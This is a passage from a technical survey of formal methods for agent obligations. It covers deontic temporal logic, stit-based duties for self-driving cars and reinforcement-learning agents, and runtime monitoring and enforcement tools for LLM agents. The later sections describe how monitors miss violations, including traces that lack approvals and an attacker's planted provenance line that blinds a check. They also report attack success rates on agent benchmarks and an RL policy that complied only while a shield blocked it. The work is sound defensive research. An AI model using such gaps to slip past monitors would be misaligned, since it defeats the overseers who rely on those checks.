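- □(order → P personal)
- □(P personal → P medical)
- □(no P personal → F personal)
- □(no P medical → F medical)

The company's trace contains no order, so neither permission holds and collecting the medical information is a violation. If hospitals gained a new right to collect personal information, adding one rule would give them both permissions.

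Soldà and colleagues represent the gentle murder paradox with four formulas: □F kill, □(kill → O gentle), □(O gentle → O kill) and ○kill. The last means that the agent kills at position 1.

| Position | What the state contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | F kill |
| 1 | kill, F kill, O gentle, O kill |
| 2 and later | F kill |

At position 1, killing is both forbidden and obligatory, which axiom D would rule out. DeoTEL has a weaker axiom, which rules out such a conflict only if the state leaves open whether the agent kills. Here the agent has already killed, so the axiom doesn't apply and the theory remains consistent. But it still implies that the killer ought to kill, which few people would accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a solution to these paradoxes should ideally produce no such conflicts, and by that standard DeoTEL doesn't fully solve them.

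DeoTEL handles duties that continue after a breach better than LTL does. Suppose anyone who tests positive for a disease must stay in quarantine until they test negative. In LTL we could write □(positive → (quarantine W negative)), but a person who goes out on the first day violates this formula permanently, whether they then return home or stay out all week. DeoTEL uses a "repeater", which produces a new obligation at each step until the negative test. Each day can then bring a separate violation, a violation can create a duty to pay a fine by the end of the month, and the end of a lockdown can cancel the remaining obligations. When obligations repeat, we also have to know which deadline goes with which violation. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) addresses this by extending the branching-time logic CTL* with variables that store times.

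This expressive power makes DeoTEL harder to compute with than LTL. Deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the length of the theory. The corresponding problem for LTL is PSPACE-complete. Soldà and colleagues had not yet implemented the logic, and it covers only a single agent.

They also identify a fragment of DeoTEL that is PSPACE-complete, has a polynomial-size translation into LTL, and covers all the examples in their paper. Part of the translation replaces each O p with a new atomic proposition, such as "reporting_obligatory". An ordinary LTL formula can then describe a breach without contradiction, as in reporting_obligatory ∧ ¬reported. The new proposition has no special meaning in LTL, so the modeller has to supply the rules for when the obligation begins, when it ends and what follows from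 breaking it.

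## What an agent ought to do at a given moment

We can derive an agent's obligations from how good its possible futures are, instead of writing a rule for when each obligation begins and ends. The philosopher John Horty did this in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) with a theory called dominance act utilitarianism. Roughly, an agent ought to bring about whatever all its best available actions guarantee. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) applies the theory to self-driving cars and gives an algorithm that checks whether a controller has a given obligation.

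They chose Horty's logic because it covers what a car will, can and ought to do, and also what it "sees to it that" it does. For example, a car that slides on ice ends up in a new lane without seeing to it that it changes lanes.

### Histories, actions and values

The theory uses a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A history is one complete path through the tree, and each history has a numerical value. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent takes it. Each history that passes through a moment belongs to exactly one of the agent's actions at that moment.

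Suppose a car is approaching slower traffic and can either brake or hold its speed:

| Action | History | Value | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake | h1 | 5 | no |
| brake | h2 | 6 | no |
| hold speed | h3 | 1 | yes |
| hold speed | h4 | 4 | no |

An agent sees to it that φ if φ is true on every history in the action it takes. The formula [cstit: φ] expresses this, with the agent's name omitted. The abbreviation "cstit" stands for "Chellas sees to it that", after the logician Brian Chellas. The car sees to it that there is no collision if it brakes, but not if it holds its speed, even on h4, where no collision occurs.

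One action dominates another if each of its histories is worth at least as much as every history in the other. It strictly dominates the other if the other doesn't also dominate it, and an action is optimal if no other action strictly dominates it. The formula ⊙[cstit: φ], "the agent ought to see to it that φ", is true at a moment exactly when φ is true on every history in every optimal action.

In the table, the worst result of braking (5) is better than the best result of holding speed (4), so braking is the only optimal action. Neither braking history contains a collision, so the car ought to see to it that there is none. This obligation holds at the moment of choice even on h3, where the car holds its speed and crashes. So ⊙, unlike □, doesn't imply that the agent does what it ought to do.

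If the value of h4 is changed from 4 to 7, holding speed could turn out better than braking (7 against 6) or worse (1 against 5), so neither action dominates and both are optimal. Since one of them can lead to a collision, the car no longer has an obligation to avoid one. An expected-value rule would restore the obligation if the two histories in each action are equally likely, because braking then averages 5.5 and holding speed averages 4, which makes braking the only best action again.

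When other agents are choosing at the same moment, the definition compares actions separately for each thing the others might do. Suppose h4 is worth 5.5, and the outcome depends on the car in front:

| | Car in front brakes | Car in front drives on |
|---|---|---|
| brake | 5 | 6 |
| hold speed | 1 | 5.5 |

Braking is better in both columns, so it dominates. If the uncertainty came from something other than an agent's choice, such as the road surface, we would compare whole rows, and neither action would dominate because 5.5 is more than 5.

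The φ inside these operators can be any formula of CTL*, which contains LTL. A designer can therefore write ⊙[cstit: □¬collision], which requires every optimal action to guarantee that a collision never occurs.

### Obligations nobody wrote down

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, show how breaching one duty can create another. A car is behind a slower one and could overtake by entering the opposite lane. The histories in which it stays in its lane have the highest value, so it ought not to change lanes. If it changes lanes anyway, the best remaining histories are those in which it returns within two steps, so it now ought to return within two steps. This second duty does not need a separate rule, although it would in LTL.

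The same mechanism produces obligations that few people would recognise. If braking always wears the brake pads, the car ought to see to it that its brake pads wear. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept such results. In their example, a limit on the motor's energy use counts as an obligation if it holds on all the best histories, even if nobody considered energy when valuing those histories.

A stricter operator, [dstit: φ], means that the agent deliberately sees to it that φ. It also requires that φ be false on at least one history through the moment. In the first sense, a car sees to it that two plus two is four, since this is true whatever the car does, but the car doesn't deliberately see to it.

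### When the agent doesn't know which action is best

So far, what the agent ought to do has depended on the values of the histories it actually faces, whether or not it can tell which those are. Three of Horty's puzzles show the problem with this. In the version given in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019), someone hides a coin under their hand, and the agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. The puzzles differ in what the agent gets for refraining.

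| Payment for refraining | Actions that are in fact optimal | Actions that are optimal given what the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | the correct bet | all three |
| €10 | the correct bet, refraining | refraining |
| €0 | the correct bet | both bets |

In the first puzzle, the agent objectively ought to bet, whichever way the coin landed. It knows this, although betting could cost it a guaranteed €5. In the second, it has no objective obligation to refrain, although refraining gets it the full €10 without risk. In the third, it ought to win, but it has no action that it knows will win.

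Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add a subjective "ought". One action subjectively dominates another if it does at least as well in every situation the agent can't tell apart from its own. Under this definition, the agent has no duty to bet in the first puzzle and ought to refrain in the second. In the third, it ought to bet but has no duty to win.

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) bases a further "ought" on belief and expected value. In its example, an anaesthetist reads an incorrect chart, believes that the patient has an empty stomach, and gives an anaesthetic that kills him. She ought not to have given it according to the real histories, but she ought to have according to the expected value of her options under her beliefs. A verifier has to choose between these two standards when an agent has faulty sensors.

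### Rules for self-driving cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules proposed by Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology division. The aim is that if every car followed them, there would be no accidents. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list six:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.
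6. To change lanes, you do not have to wait forever for a perfect gap.

They found rules 4 and 5 too vague to formalise. The others took more decisions than their wording suggests.

Rule 1 could be written as ⊙[cstit: ¬rear_end], but this obligation lapses if a rear-end collision becomes unavoidable. The alternative is ⊙[cstit: ¬[dstit: rear_end]], under which the car must not deliberately guarantee such a collision. This obligation stays in force when a crash is unavoidable, but the car then complies trivially. The obligation is also weak. A car that speeds towards a stationary lorry doesn't guarantee a collision as long as the lorry might still pull away. If that chance lasts until it is too late to brake, the car never violates the obligation, even if it crashes.

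For rule 3, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first tried an obligation not to proceed unless everyone else has given way. They rejected it because a car that slides into a junction on a wet road can't avoid proceeding, so its obligation reduces to making everyone else give way, which is unreasonable. They replaced it with □(¬granted → ¬proceed), which seems to have the same problem. "If you aren't granted the right of way, don't proceed" is equivalent to "don't proceed, or be granted the right of way", so a car that can't avoid proceeding is again left with only the obligation to be granted the right of way. They also add a duty for the cars as a group to give somebody the right of way, since otherwise nobody would move.

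Rule 6 was an obligation in their 2020 paper and a permission in 2021. An agent has permission for φ if it isn't obliged to see to it that φ is false. With the rule as a permission, a car may go without waiting for a perfect gap, but a car that waits doesn't violate the rule.

### Do the rules permit causing other people's accidents?

Under RSS, a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a car can also facilitate an accident between two other cars. For example, by braking repeatedly it may make the car behind brake too, and a third car may then run into the second. Their argument has four steps:

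1. RSS accepts that a car may refrain from refraining from facilitating such an accident.
2. To facilitate an accident is to deliberately see to it that it happens.
3. Refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it.
4. So RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents between others.

Step 3 is a theorem of the logic. If some action deliberately guarantees the accident, refraining means taking an action that doesn't guarantee it, and refraining from that means taking one that does. If no action deliberately guarantees the accident, both sides of the equivalence are false.

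Step 2 is harder to accept. An agent sees to an accident only if its choice guarantees one, and the braking car doesn't guarantee an accident if the third driver can still stop in time. Stit models also assume that one agent's choice never removes another agent's options at the same moment. The formula therefore covers a car that makes an accident certain, but in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's examples the car makes an accident more likely.

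Step 1 moves from "not responsible" to "permitted". In this logic a permission is only the absence of a prohibition, so the step is legitimate if no rule forbids the conduct. But in that case the argument doesn't need double refraining. Rule 5, which the formalisation omits, could well forbid the conduct, since it requires a driver who can avoid an accident by braking less to do so. The formalised rules leave a gap, but whether all six rules do depends on what rule 5 means.

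### Which obligations carry over

An agent may have an obligation at one moment and lose it at the next. Suppose a car ought to be in the slow lane at the next moment, but stays in the fast lane. When that moment comes, no action can put the car in the slow lane immediately, so it no longer has an obligation to be there.

An obligation can also disappear while the agent could still fulfil it. Suppose a courier can deliver a parcel today, which is worth 10, or wait. If it waits, it can deliver tomorrow, worth 3, or take a different job, worth 5. Today the courier ought to see to it that it eventually delivers the parcel. If it waits, its best action tomorrow is the other job, so it is no longer obliged to deliver. Most people would say that it still ought to. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want the logic to match this kind of intuition, and give the example of someone who ought to visit an ill relative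 today or tomorrow and doesn't go today.

In both cases the agent has acted non-optimally. For an agent whose current action is optimal, they prove this pattern:

(⊙[cstit: ○φ] ∧ optimal) → ○⊙[cstit: φ]

The printed proof shows only that φ is true at the next moment on the current history. The conclusion requires φ to be true on every history in every action that is optimal at the next moment. The missing step comes from a condition on these models, "no choice between undivided histories", which their 2020 paper states in an appendix. Under this condition, two histories that share a later moment must belong to the same action now.

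Let m be the current moment, K the action the agent takes, and m⁺ the next moment. Every history through m⁺ shares that moment with the current history, so it belongs to K. Since K is optimal, ○φ is true at m on every history in K. So φ is true at m⁺ on every history through m⁺. Every action available at m⁺, including the optimal ones, therefore guarantees φ, so the obligation holds.

The completed proof also shows that the pattern tells us little, because φ is true at m⁺ whatever the agent does, so the agent can't violate the obligation that carries over. The same is true of their rule about "eventually". If the agent ought to see to it that ◇φ and acts optimally, and φ can't be true yet, the obligation continues, but every history from then on already satisfies it.

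Shea-Blymyer and Abbas get the result they want for the ill relative by allowing only models in which, if the agent fails to visit today and could still guarantee a visit tomorrow, every optimal action tomorrow guarantees one. This is very close to assuming the conclusion, because whoever assigns the values has to choose them so that visiting tomorrow is best.

### Checking which obligations a controller has

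Engineers usually model a controller as a finite automaton, which generates the tree of histories. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give each transition a weight and combine the weights along a run into a value. For example, if each weight is the time left before a possible collision, the value of a run could be its smallest weight, which measures its closest call. To check ⊙[cstit: φ] at the starting state, their algorithm works as follows:

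1. For each available action, build a version of the automaton in which every run begins with that action.
2. Find the lowest and highest values of the runs in each version.
3. Discard an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of another.
4. Use an ordinary CTL* model checker to test whether φ is true on every run of each version that remains.

The agent has the obligation if every test succeeds. In the original braking example, the ranges are 5 to 6 and 1 to 4, so the algorithm discards holding speed and tests only braking. The algorithm compares only ranges, so it would miss the obligation in the example with the car in front, where 5 to 6 overlaps with 1 to 5.5.

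An agent can have an obligation without meeting it. A positive answer means that the best actions guarantee φ, but the controller might still choose another action. In the braking example, the car has an obligation to avoid a collision, yet the example fails an ordinary LTL check of □¬collision because it has a run with a collision. To conclude that a controller meets its obligations, we must also know that it always takes an optimal action.

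Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the algorithm on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. In their model, another car could do something reckless at almost any time, so a collision was possible from every state except the one in which the car has given up merging. They found that in all the other states the car had no obligation to avoid collisions, whether permanently or just at the next moment. They conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the cars as a group. They are right that a single car can't guarantee it, but we hold individual drivers to a duty of care even though no driver can rule out a crash.

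The obligation failed even in the conditional form "given that there is never a collision, see to it that there is never a collision", which sounds like a tautology. Under their definition, the condition limits which histories count when comparing actions, but the chosen action must still guarantee the result on all its histories.

The controller had permission to merge assertively, but only trivially. The car waited for the right of way in every run from the state where it enters the highway. Because the controller had no alternative to waiting, it never waited deliberately, and so the permission held.

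They then changed the model so that a collision was possible only if the car refused to yield and the other driver was aggressive. With a high weight on yielding, the car was obligated at the point of entry not to collide at the next moment. With weights that made refusing to yield optimal, the car lost that obligation and gained permission to drive aggressively, although both cars could still make the same moves.

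### Expected value and learning agents

A logic with probabilities can express a weaker duty than a guarantee, such as keeping the chance of a collision below 1%. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced one in 2022, expected act utilitarianism, and developed it for reinforcement learning in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They apply it to Markov decision processes, which are models with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The quality of an action is the expected value of taking it and acting as well as possible afterwards:

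Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′)

The sum is over the moments m′ that K may lead to, and the maximum is over the actions K′ available at m′. The optimal actions are those with the highest Q. The obligations use formulas of the probabilistic logic PCTL.

The 2024 paper adds strategic obligations, which depend on the agent's whole policy. Suppose a delivery takes two days, and the courier could turn back on the second. Setting out today does not guarantee delivery, so the courier has no obligation of the earlier kind to deliver. It has a strategic obligation to deliver if every optimal policy, followed to the end, guarantees delivery.

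The checker computes an optimal policy, removes from the model every action the policy doesn't use, and passes the result to the probabilistic model checker Storm. If several policies are optimal, it keeps only one, so a positive answer may not hold for the others. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions, the reported checks of strategic obligations took 21 to 25 seconds each.

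Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the drone in a different direction. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, so the best policy takes the shortest route, which passes a playground. The designers want it to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. The best policy has an expected utility of 142 but almost no chance of complying, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried three ways of changing the policy.

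| Method | How it changes the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| line search | mixes the safest policy with the highest-scoring one | no compliant mixture scored higher than the safest policy itself |
| average gradient | makes small changes that balance utility and compliance | compliance near 1, utility just under 110 |
| alternating gradient | improves compliance when it is below 0.75, and utility otherwise | compliance around 0.75, utility almost 120 |

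The alternating method wastes the least utility, but its probability of compliance keeps moving above and below 0.75, so the designer has to make sure the version they deploy complies with a probability above 0.75.

In a further test on 24 random grids, the agent didn't know the rewards in advance, and a "shield" blocked forbidden moves while it explored. When the agent learned from rewards alone, it came to depend on the shield. Without the shield, its policy complied with an average probability below 0.2.

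Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a compliant policy and improve it one state at a time, accepting a new action only if it raises utility and passes a compliance test. This method found the best compliant policy on a four-state model, but on a six-state model it stopped at a worse policy because no single change would have improved it. Adding random changes helped, but for the harder of two constraints, even the best setting found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

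Makarova and Abbas also present a proof that every policy their algorithm produces complies, but the test in the published algorithm seems too weak to guarantee this. It calculates the chance of success if the agent takes the new action once and then returns to its old policy. Suppose a robot at a junction can either deliver a parcel, which ends its job, or walk to a charging point, which earns a reward and leads only back to the junction. Its old policy is to deliver. Walking to the charging point passes the test because the robot would then return and deliver the parcel. But under the new policy, it walks to the charging point every time it reaches the junction and never delivers. Checking the final policy separately, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments, would reveal this failure.

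### Where the values come from

These obligations are only as good as the values behind them. A car whose designer rewarded it for ramming others would have, in this sense, an obligation to ram them. In the braking example, expected value restored the obligation when h4 was worth 7. If h4 were worth 11, holding speed would average 6 and beat braking, and the obligation would lapse again. A designer could restore it by making the collision worth −100, but the logic doesn't determine which number is right. Dominance needs only the order of the values, while expected value also depends on their sizes and on the probabilities, so it settles more cases but requires more numbers that could be wrong.

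The models for self-driving cars also give each history a single value that all the agents share. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) call this a simplifying assumption and justify it by the RSS premise that all cars follow the same rules to avoid collisions. The assumption doesn't hold when two drivers both want to merge first, because they value the possible futures differently.

The drone raises a more basic problem. Its best policy takes it over the playground, so by the definition the drone has no strategic obligation to stay away. The designers added the requirement to avoid the playground themselves and changed the policy to fit. Makarova and Abbas suggest that such a requirement reflects a second, unstated reward, under which complying is optimal. They admit that this is circular if that reward can't be built from single-step rewards. Someone would then need a logical criterion for which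 histories deserve a high value, and the requirement was already such a criterion. This goes against Horty's starting point, which was to derive obligations from values.

Checking obligations can still help test the rewards. Designers can write down what the agent ought to do, without looking at the rewards, and then check whether the optimal policy guarantees it. For the drone, this would show before any flight that rewarding only fast delivery sends it over the playground.

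## Agents that run on learned models

A neural network has no readable beliefs or plans because it computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Usually nobody can point to a number in it that means "I have found a survivor". A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text, so it can write out a plan in English, but nothing forces its next output to follow that plan. A BDI agent's interpreter, in contrast, acts only on its stored plans.

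An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as a customer database or a payment system. The LLM acts by writing a tool call, which ordinary software carries out. Nobody can test the LLM on every possible input, because LLMs read text as tokens (words or parts of words), and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,000 tokens.

An LLM's outputs are usually random as well. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it samples the next token from these probabilities. The standard calculation never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so if the agent has a payment tool, at least one of its possible runs contains an unauthorised payment, however unlikely. Because compliance covers every possible trace, an unrestricted LLM agent violates any rule against a sequence of calls that it could write out.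 If the software always picks the most likely token instead, compliance depends on how the agent responds to each input.

### Four things to check instead

Verifiers can still check parts of such a system, or the actions it takes.

| Object of the check | When | What a positive result covers |
|---|---|---|
| a plan | before the agent carries it out | that plan, if the agent follows it and the tools behave as expected |
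| a finite model of the software around the LLM | before deployment | every run of the model, whatever the LLM writes |
| the agent's actions | as they occur | the actions that the monitor sees |
| a small neural controller and a model of its environment | before deployment | every run of the two together |

A plan written as a list of tool calls is easy to check. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define a plan as a finite sequence of calls and count it as safe if its trace satisfies a formula under the finite-trace rules of LTLf. For example, the rule ¬refund W authenticated forbids a refund until the customer is authenticated. If a plan looks up an order, refunds it and then authenticates the customer, one pass through the list shows that it breaks the rule at the second call. However, a plan fixes only the calls, not their results. A plan that authenticates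 first can still go wrong if the authentication fails and the agent issues the refund anyway. Many LLM agents also choose each call after reading the result of the last one, so the calls they make may differ from the plan that was checked.

A model of the surrounding software can support a stronger result. Suppose ordinary code stands between the LLM and the payment system, and ignores any payment request until a manager has approved the payment. The model has three states, "waiting", "approved" and "paid", and the LLM may request anything in any state. A model checker can prove □(pay → authorised) for this model, because the only way into "paid" is through "approved". The proof covers all behaviours of the model and holds for any LLM, including one that an attacker has manipulated. It treats the LLM's output as an unpredictable input, just as AJPF can treat a network's answer of "human"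 or "no human".

The same model does not satisfy ◇reported, because on one of its traces the LLM never requests a report. A fairness assumption would rule out that trace, but it would be an assumption about the LLM, which nobody can inspect.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A runtime monitor reads a trace as it unfolds, so at any moment it has seen only a finite prefix. A version of LTL called LTL₃ therefore has three verdicts, which Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, set out as follows:

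- **true** if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula
- **false** if every infinite continuation violates it
- **open** (written "?") in all other cases

A monitor for □(pay → authorised) returns false after a single unauthorised payment. Without one, the verdict stays open however many authorised payments have been made, because the next might lack authorisation, so no finite prefix can confirm the formula.

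By contrast, a monitor can confirm ◇reported but never refute it, because it is a liveness property. The first report makes the verdict true, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Until then, the verdict stays open.

A formula such as ¬refund W authenticated can get either verdict, true if the customer authenticates first and false if the refund comes first. The verdict on a formula such as □(found → ◇reported) stays open forever, because any prefix can continue in a way that satisfies the formula and in a way that violates it. Researchers call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation of it can lead to a true or false verdict. A prefix with an open verdict isn't necessarily ugly, as *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) points out with the formula p U q. After any number of p's the verdict is open, but the next state may settle it.

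A monitor can rewrite the formula after each state so that it describes what the rest of the trace must do. If the robot finds a survivor and doesn't report in the same state, □(found → ◇reported) becomes ◇reported ∧ □(found → ◇reported). When the robot reports, the added ◇reported drops out. The verdict is true or false when the formula simplifies to "true" or "false". Amjad and colleagues prove that this method gives exactly the LTL₃ verdicts if the program simplifies formulas well enough, and they checked their proofs with a proof assistant.

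The proviso matters because a monitor can't always compute a formula's verdict from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues give the example ◇a ∨ ◇¬a, which is true on every trace, although each half is open before the first state. The formula ◇b ∨ ◇¬c also has two open halves, but it is open as a whole, so no rule for combining two open verdicts can be right for both formulas.

A monitor's verdict of true or false is final, so the monitor automata in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) never leave a state with either output. These verdicts also depend on the monitor observing everything the formula mentions. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds three verdicts for monitors that observe only part of the trace. One of them means that the answer is unknown but the monitor will never observe a violation.

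### Blocking and replacing actions

Enforcement means checking each action before it takes effect and blocking or replacing any that would break the specification. This matters for actions such as unauthorised payments, because detecting one afterwards doesn't recover the money.

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, model blocking with a guard, a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states the system may enter. A guard enforces a norm if every run it permits complies, and enforces it perfectly if it also permits every compliant run. They prove that, in a finite system, a guard with enough lookahead can perfectly enforce any safety norm, but not every liveness norm.

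Their two-state example of a liveness norm also applies to a robot that has found a survivor. At each step the robot may wait or report, and the norm is ◇reported. A robot that waits any finite number of steps and then reports is compliant, so a perfect guard must permit all such runs. It must therefore let the robot wait again however long it has already waited. But then it will never stop a robot that waits forever, which violates the norm. A guard could prevent this by forcing the robot to report at once, or within ten steps. The norm contains no such deadline, so the guard's builder would have to choose one, and the guard would then forbid some compliant runs.

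Safety norms present a different difficulty, since a guard may detect a problem too late. In another example, one of two routes has no exits and reaches a state that breaks the norm after three steps. A guard that looks only two steps ahead lets the system take that route and later has no permissible step left. Alechina and colleagues solve this by working out in advance all the states from which a violation is inevitable and blocking entry to them, which requires a finite model of the system. They also show that one step of lookahead is enough for □p if the system can always stay in its current state and some compliant run exists from every starting state. Many office tasks satisfy this condition, since an agent that handles refunds can usually do nothing. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its guard needs to look further ahead.

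Guards in this theory control every step of the system. A program that filters an agent's tool calls controls only the agent's steps, so it can't enforce a norm that someone else can break.

### Agent-C

Several groups have recently built enforcement tools for LLM agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, in which developers write rules in a small specification language. For example, a "Before" rule can allow the agent to look up an order only if it has already called the tool that identifies the customer, the call succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer. An "After" rule requires a later call, such as closing a file after opening it. A single rule can cover every order or file, whereas ordinary LTL would need a separate proposition for each one. The language has no equivalent of LTL's "next" operator, ○.

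Agent-C checks each tool call in four steps:

1. It reads the name and arguments of the call that the LLM has written.
2. It fetches any facts that the rules need from the tools' data, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls and asks Z3, an automated logic solver, whether any way of finishing the session would satisfy the rules.
4. If Z3 finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the LLM generate another.

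With open-weight models, which anyone can run and inspect, Agent-C can return to the point where the LLM began the call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't give access to all the token probabilities, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to their models. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error message that the LLM receives at the next step.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every tool call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant, and that every session that ends normally is compliant. The proof assumes nothing about how the LLM behaves. The guarantee covers the agent's tool calls but not its messages to the customer, so an agent could still tell a customer that their refund is on its way without having issued it. The guarantee also assumes that no other program changes the tools' data in the meantime.

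The guarantee is weaker for "After" rules. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it later. If the LLM then tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C can mark the session as ending in error, but it can't make the LLM close the file. The solver also checks only what the rules allow, so it may assume that a later call will succeed when the real tool would fail.

Kamath and colleagues measured how useful the agents remained by running them on τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks, all simulated with another LLM playing the customer. They compared Agent-C with unrestricted agents and two existing safeguards, AgentSpec and DynaGuard. AgentSpec applies hand-written rules, while DynaGuard uses an LLM to judge whether the agent is following the policy. The table shows the retail results as percentages of tasks.

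| LLM | Safeguard | Followed the policy | Followed it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 |

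The claimed 100% is roughly what the theorem predicts, as long as the rules match the policy. The theorem doesn't cover the last column, which is a measured rate. Even with Agent-C, Qwen3-32B failed to complete almost half the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, it completed slightly fewer with Agent-C (35.8%) than with AgentSpec (38.7%).

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something that the policy forbids. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 4 of the 17 retail tasks and completed the harmful request in 5. With Agent-C, it followed the policy in all 17 and never completed the harmful request. These samples are small, and newer models may behave differently without a safeguard than these 2025 models did.

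Enforcement made the agents slower. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time for an ordinary task by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds. Memory use rose only from 67.7 to 69.7 GB. When Kamath and colleagues had the smaller Qwen3-8B resend the prompt instead of going back within the output, the share of retail tasks completed fell from 42.1% to 36.5%, and the agent discarded about 257 tokens per call to the system instead of 18.

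### Supervision by contracts

An agent may break a rule because of its own choice or because something else in the system failed. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, distinguish these cases with a contract, which pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Both parts are LTLf formulas whose propositions are tests a program can run on each action, such as whether the agent called a given tool or how many calls it has made so far.

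ContrAgent uses four verdicts instead of three because sessions end. A formula can be permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied for now or violated for now. For example, □(complaint → ◇reply) requires that every complaint eventually get a reply. After an unanswered complaint, the formula is violated for now, and a reply would change the verdict to satisfied for now. If the session ends before a reply, the violation becomes permanent.

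ContrAgent compiles each formula into a finite automaton and blocks the first action that would permanently violate an assumption or a guarantee. It never blocks an action because of the rule about complaints, since a reply remains possible until the session ends, so only a check of the finished trace can find a failure of that rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that when the assumption holds and the guarantee is a safety property, blocking during the run and checking the finished trace identify the same violations.

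The order of events can also affect whether a failure is attributed to the agent. Suppose the agent exceeds its refund limit at step 3 and the policy service fails at step 5. A check during the run would block the refund at step 3, but a check of the finished trace would report only that the assumption failed, because a contract requires nothing of the agent when its assumption fails.

ContrAgent's guarantee, like Agent-C's, covers only the actions it monitors. Some of its tests use a tool's output, which is available only after the call, so they can't prevent that call. Xiao and colleagues found that ContrAgent was competitive with LLM judges and other safeguards on four benchmarks. It took far less time per call because its check doesn't use an LLM.

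### When the record lacks approvals

A monitor can use only the facts in its trace. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They replayed recorded runs from existing security benchmarks through the monitor MonPoly, without running any agent. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action: destroying something, turning off a protection, spending money, sending data out, or operating a device.

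The results are measured rates:

| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| attack sequences in the STAC benchmark | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| ordinary GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

Three other monitors, one of them with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 STAC sequences, so the monitor seems to have evaluated the rules correctly. The false alarms arise because AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so a rule that risky actions need approval forbids those actions entirely. Legitimate tasks also involve payments and emails, so the rules flag them too. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this general are suitable for picking out runs for a person to review, but not for blocking.

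Turning tool calls into propositions can also introduce errors. An early version of the study recognised approvals by searching for strings such as "ack", which also matched the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. After this and a similar error were corrected, the detection rate in AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Detection also has to come early enough to help. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule was broken before the last harmful call, and in another 17.7% only at that call. The rules missed the remaining 29.9%.

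More specific rules gave fewer false alarms when the trace recorded where information came from, such as whether a payee's details came from a trusted source. But an attacker may be able to influence that record. After an attacker planted a single line, a simple check of this kind missed 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

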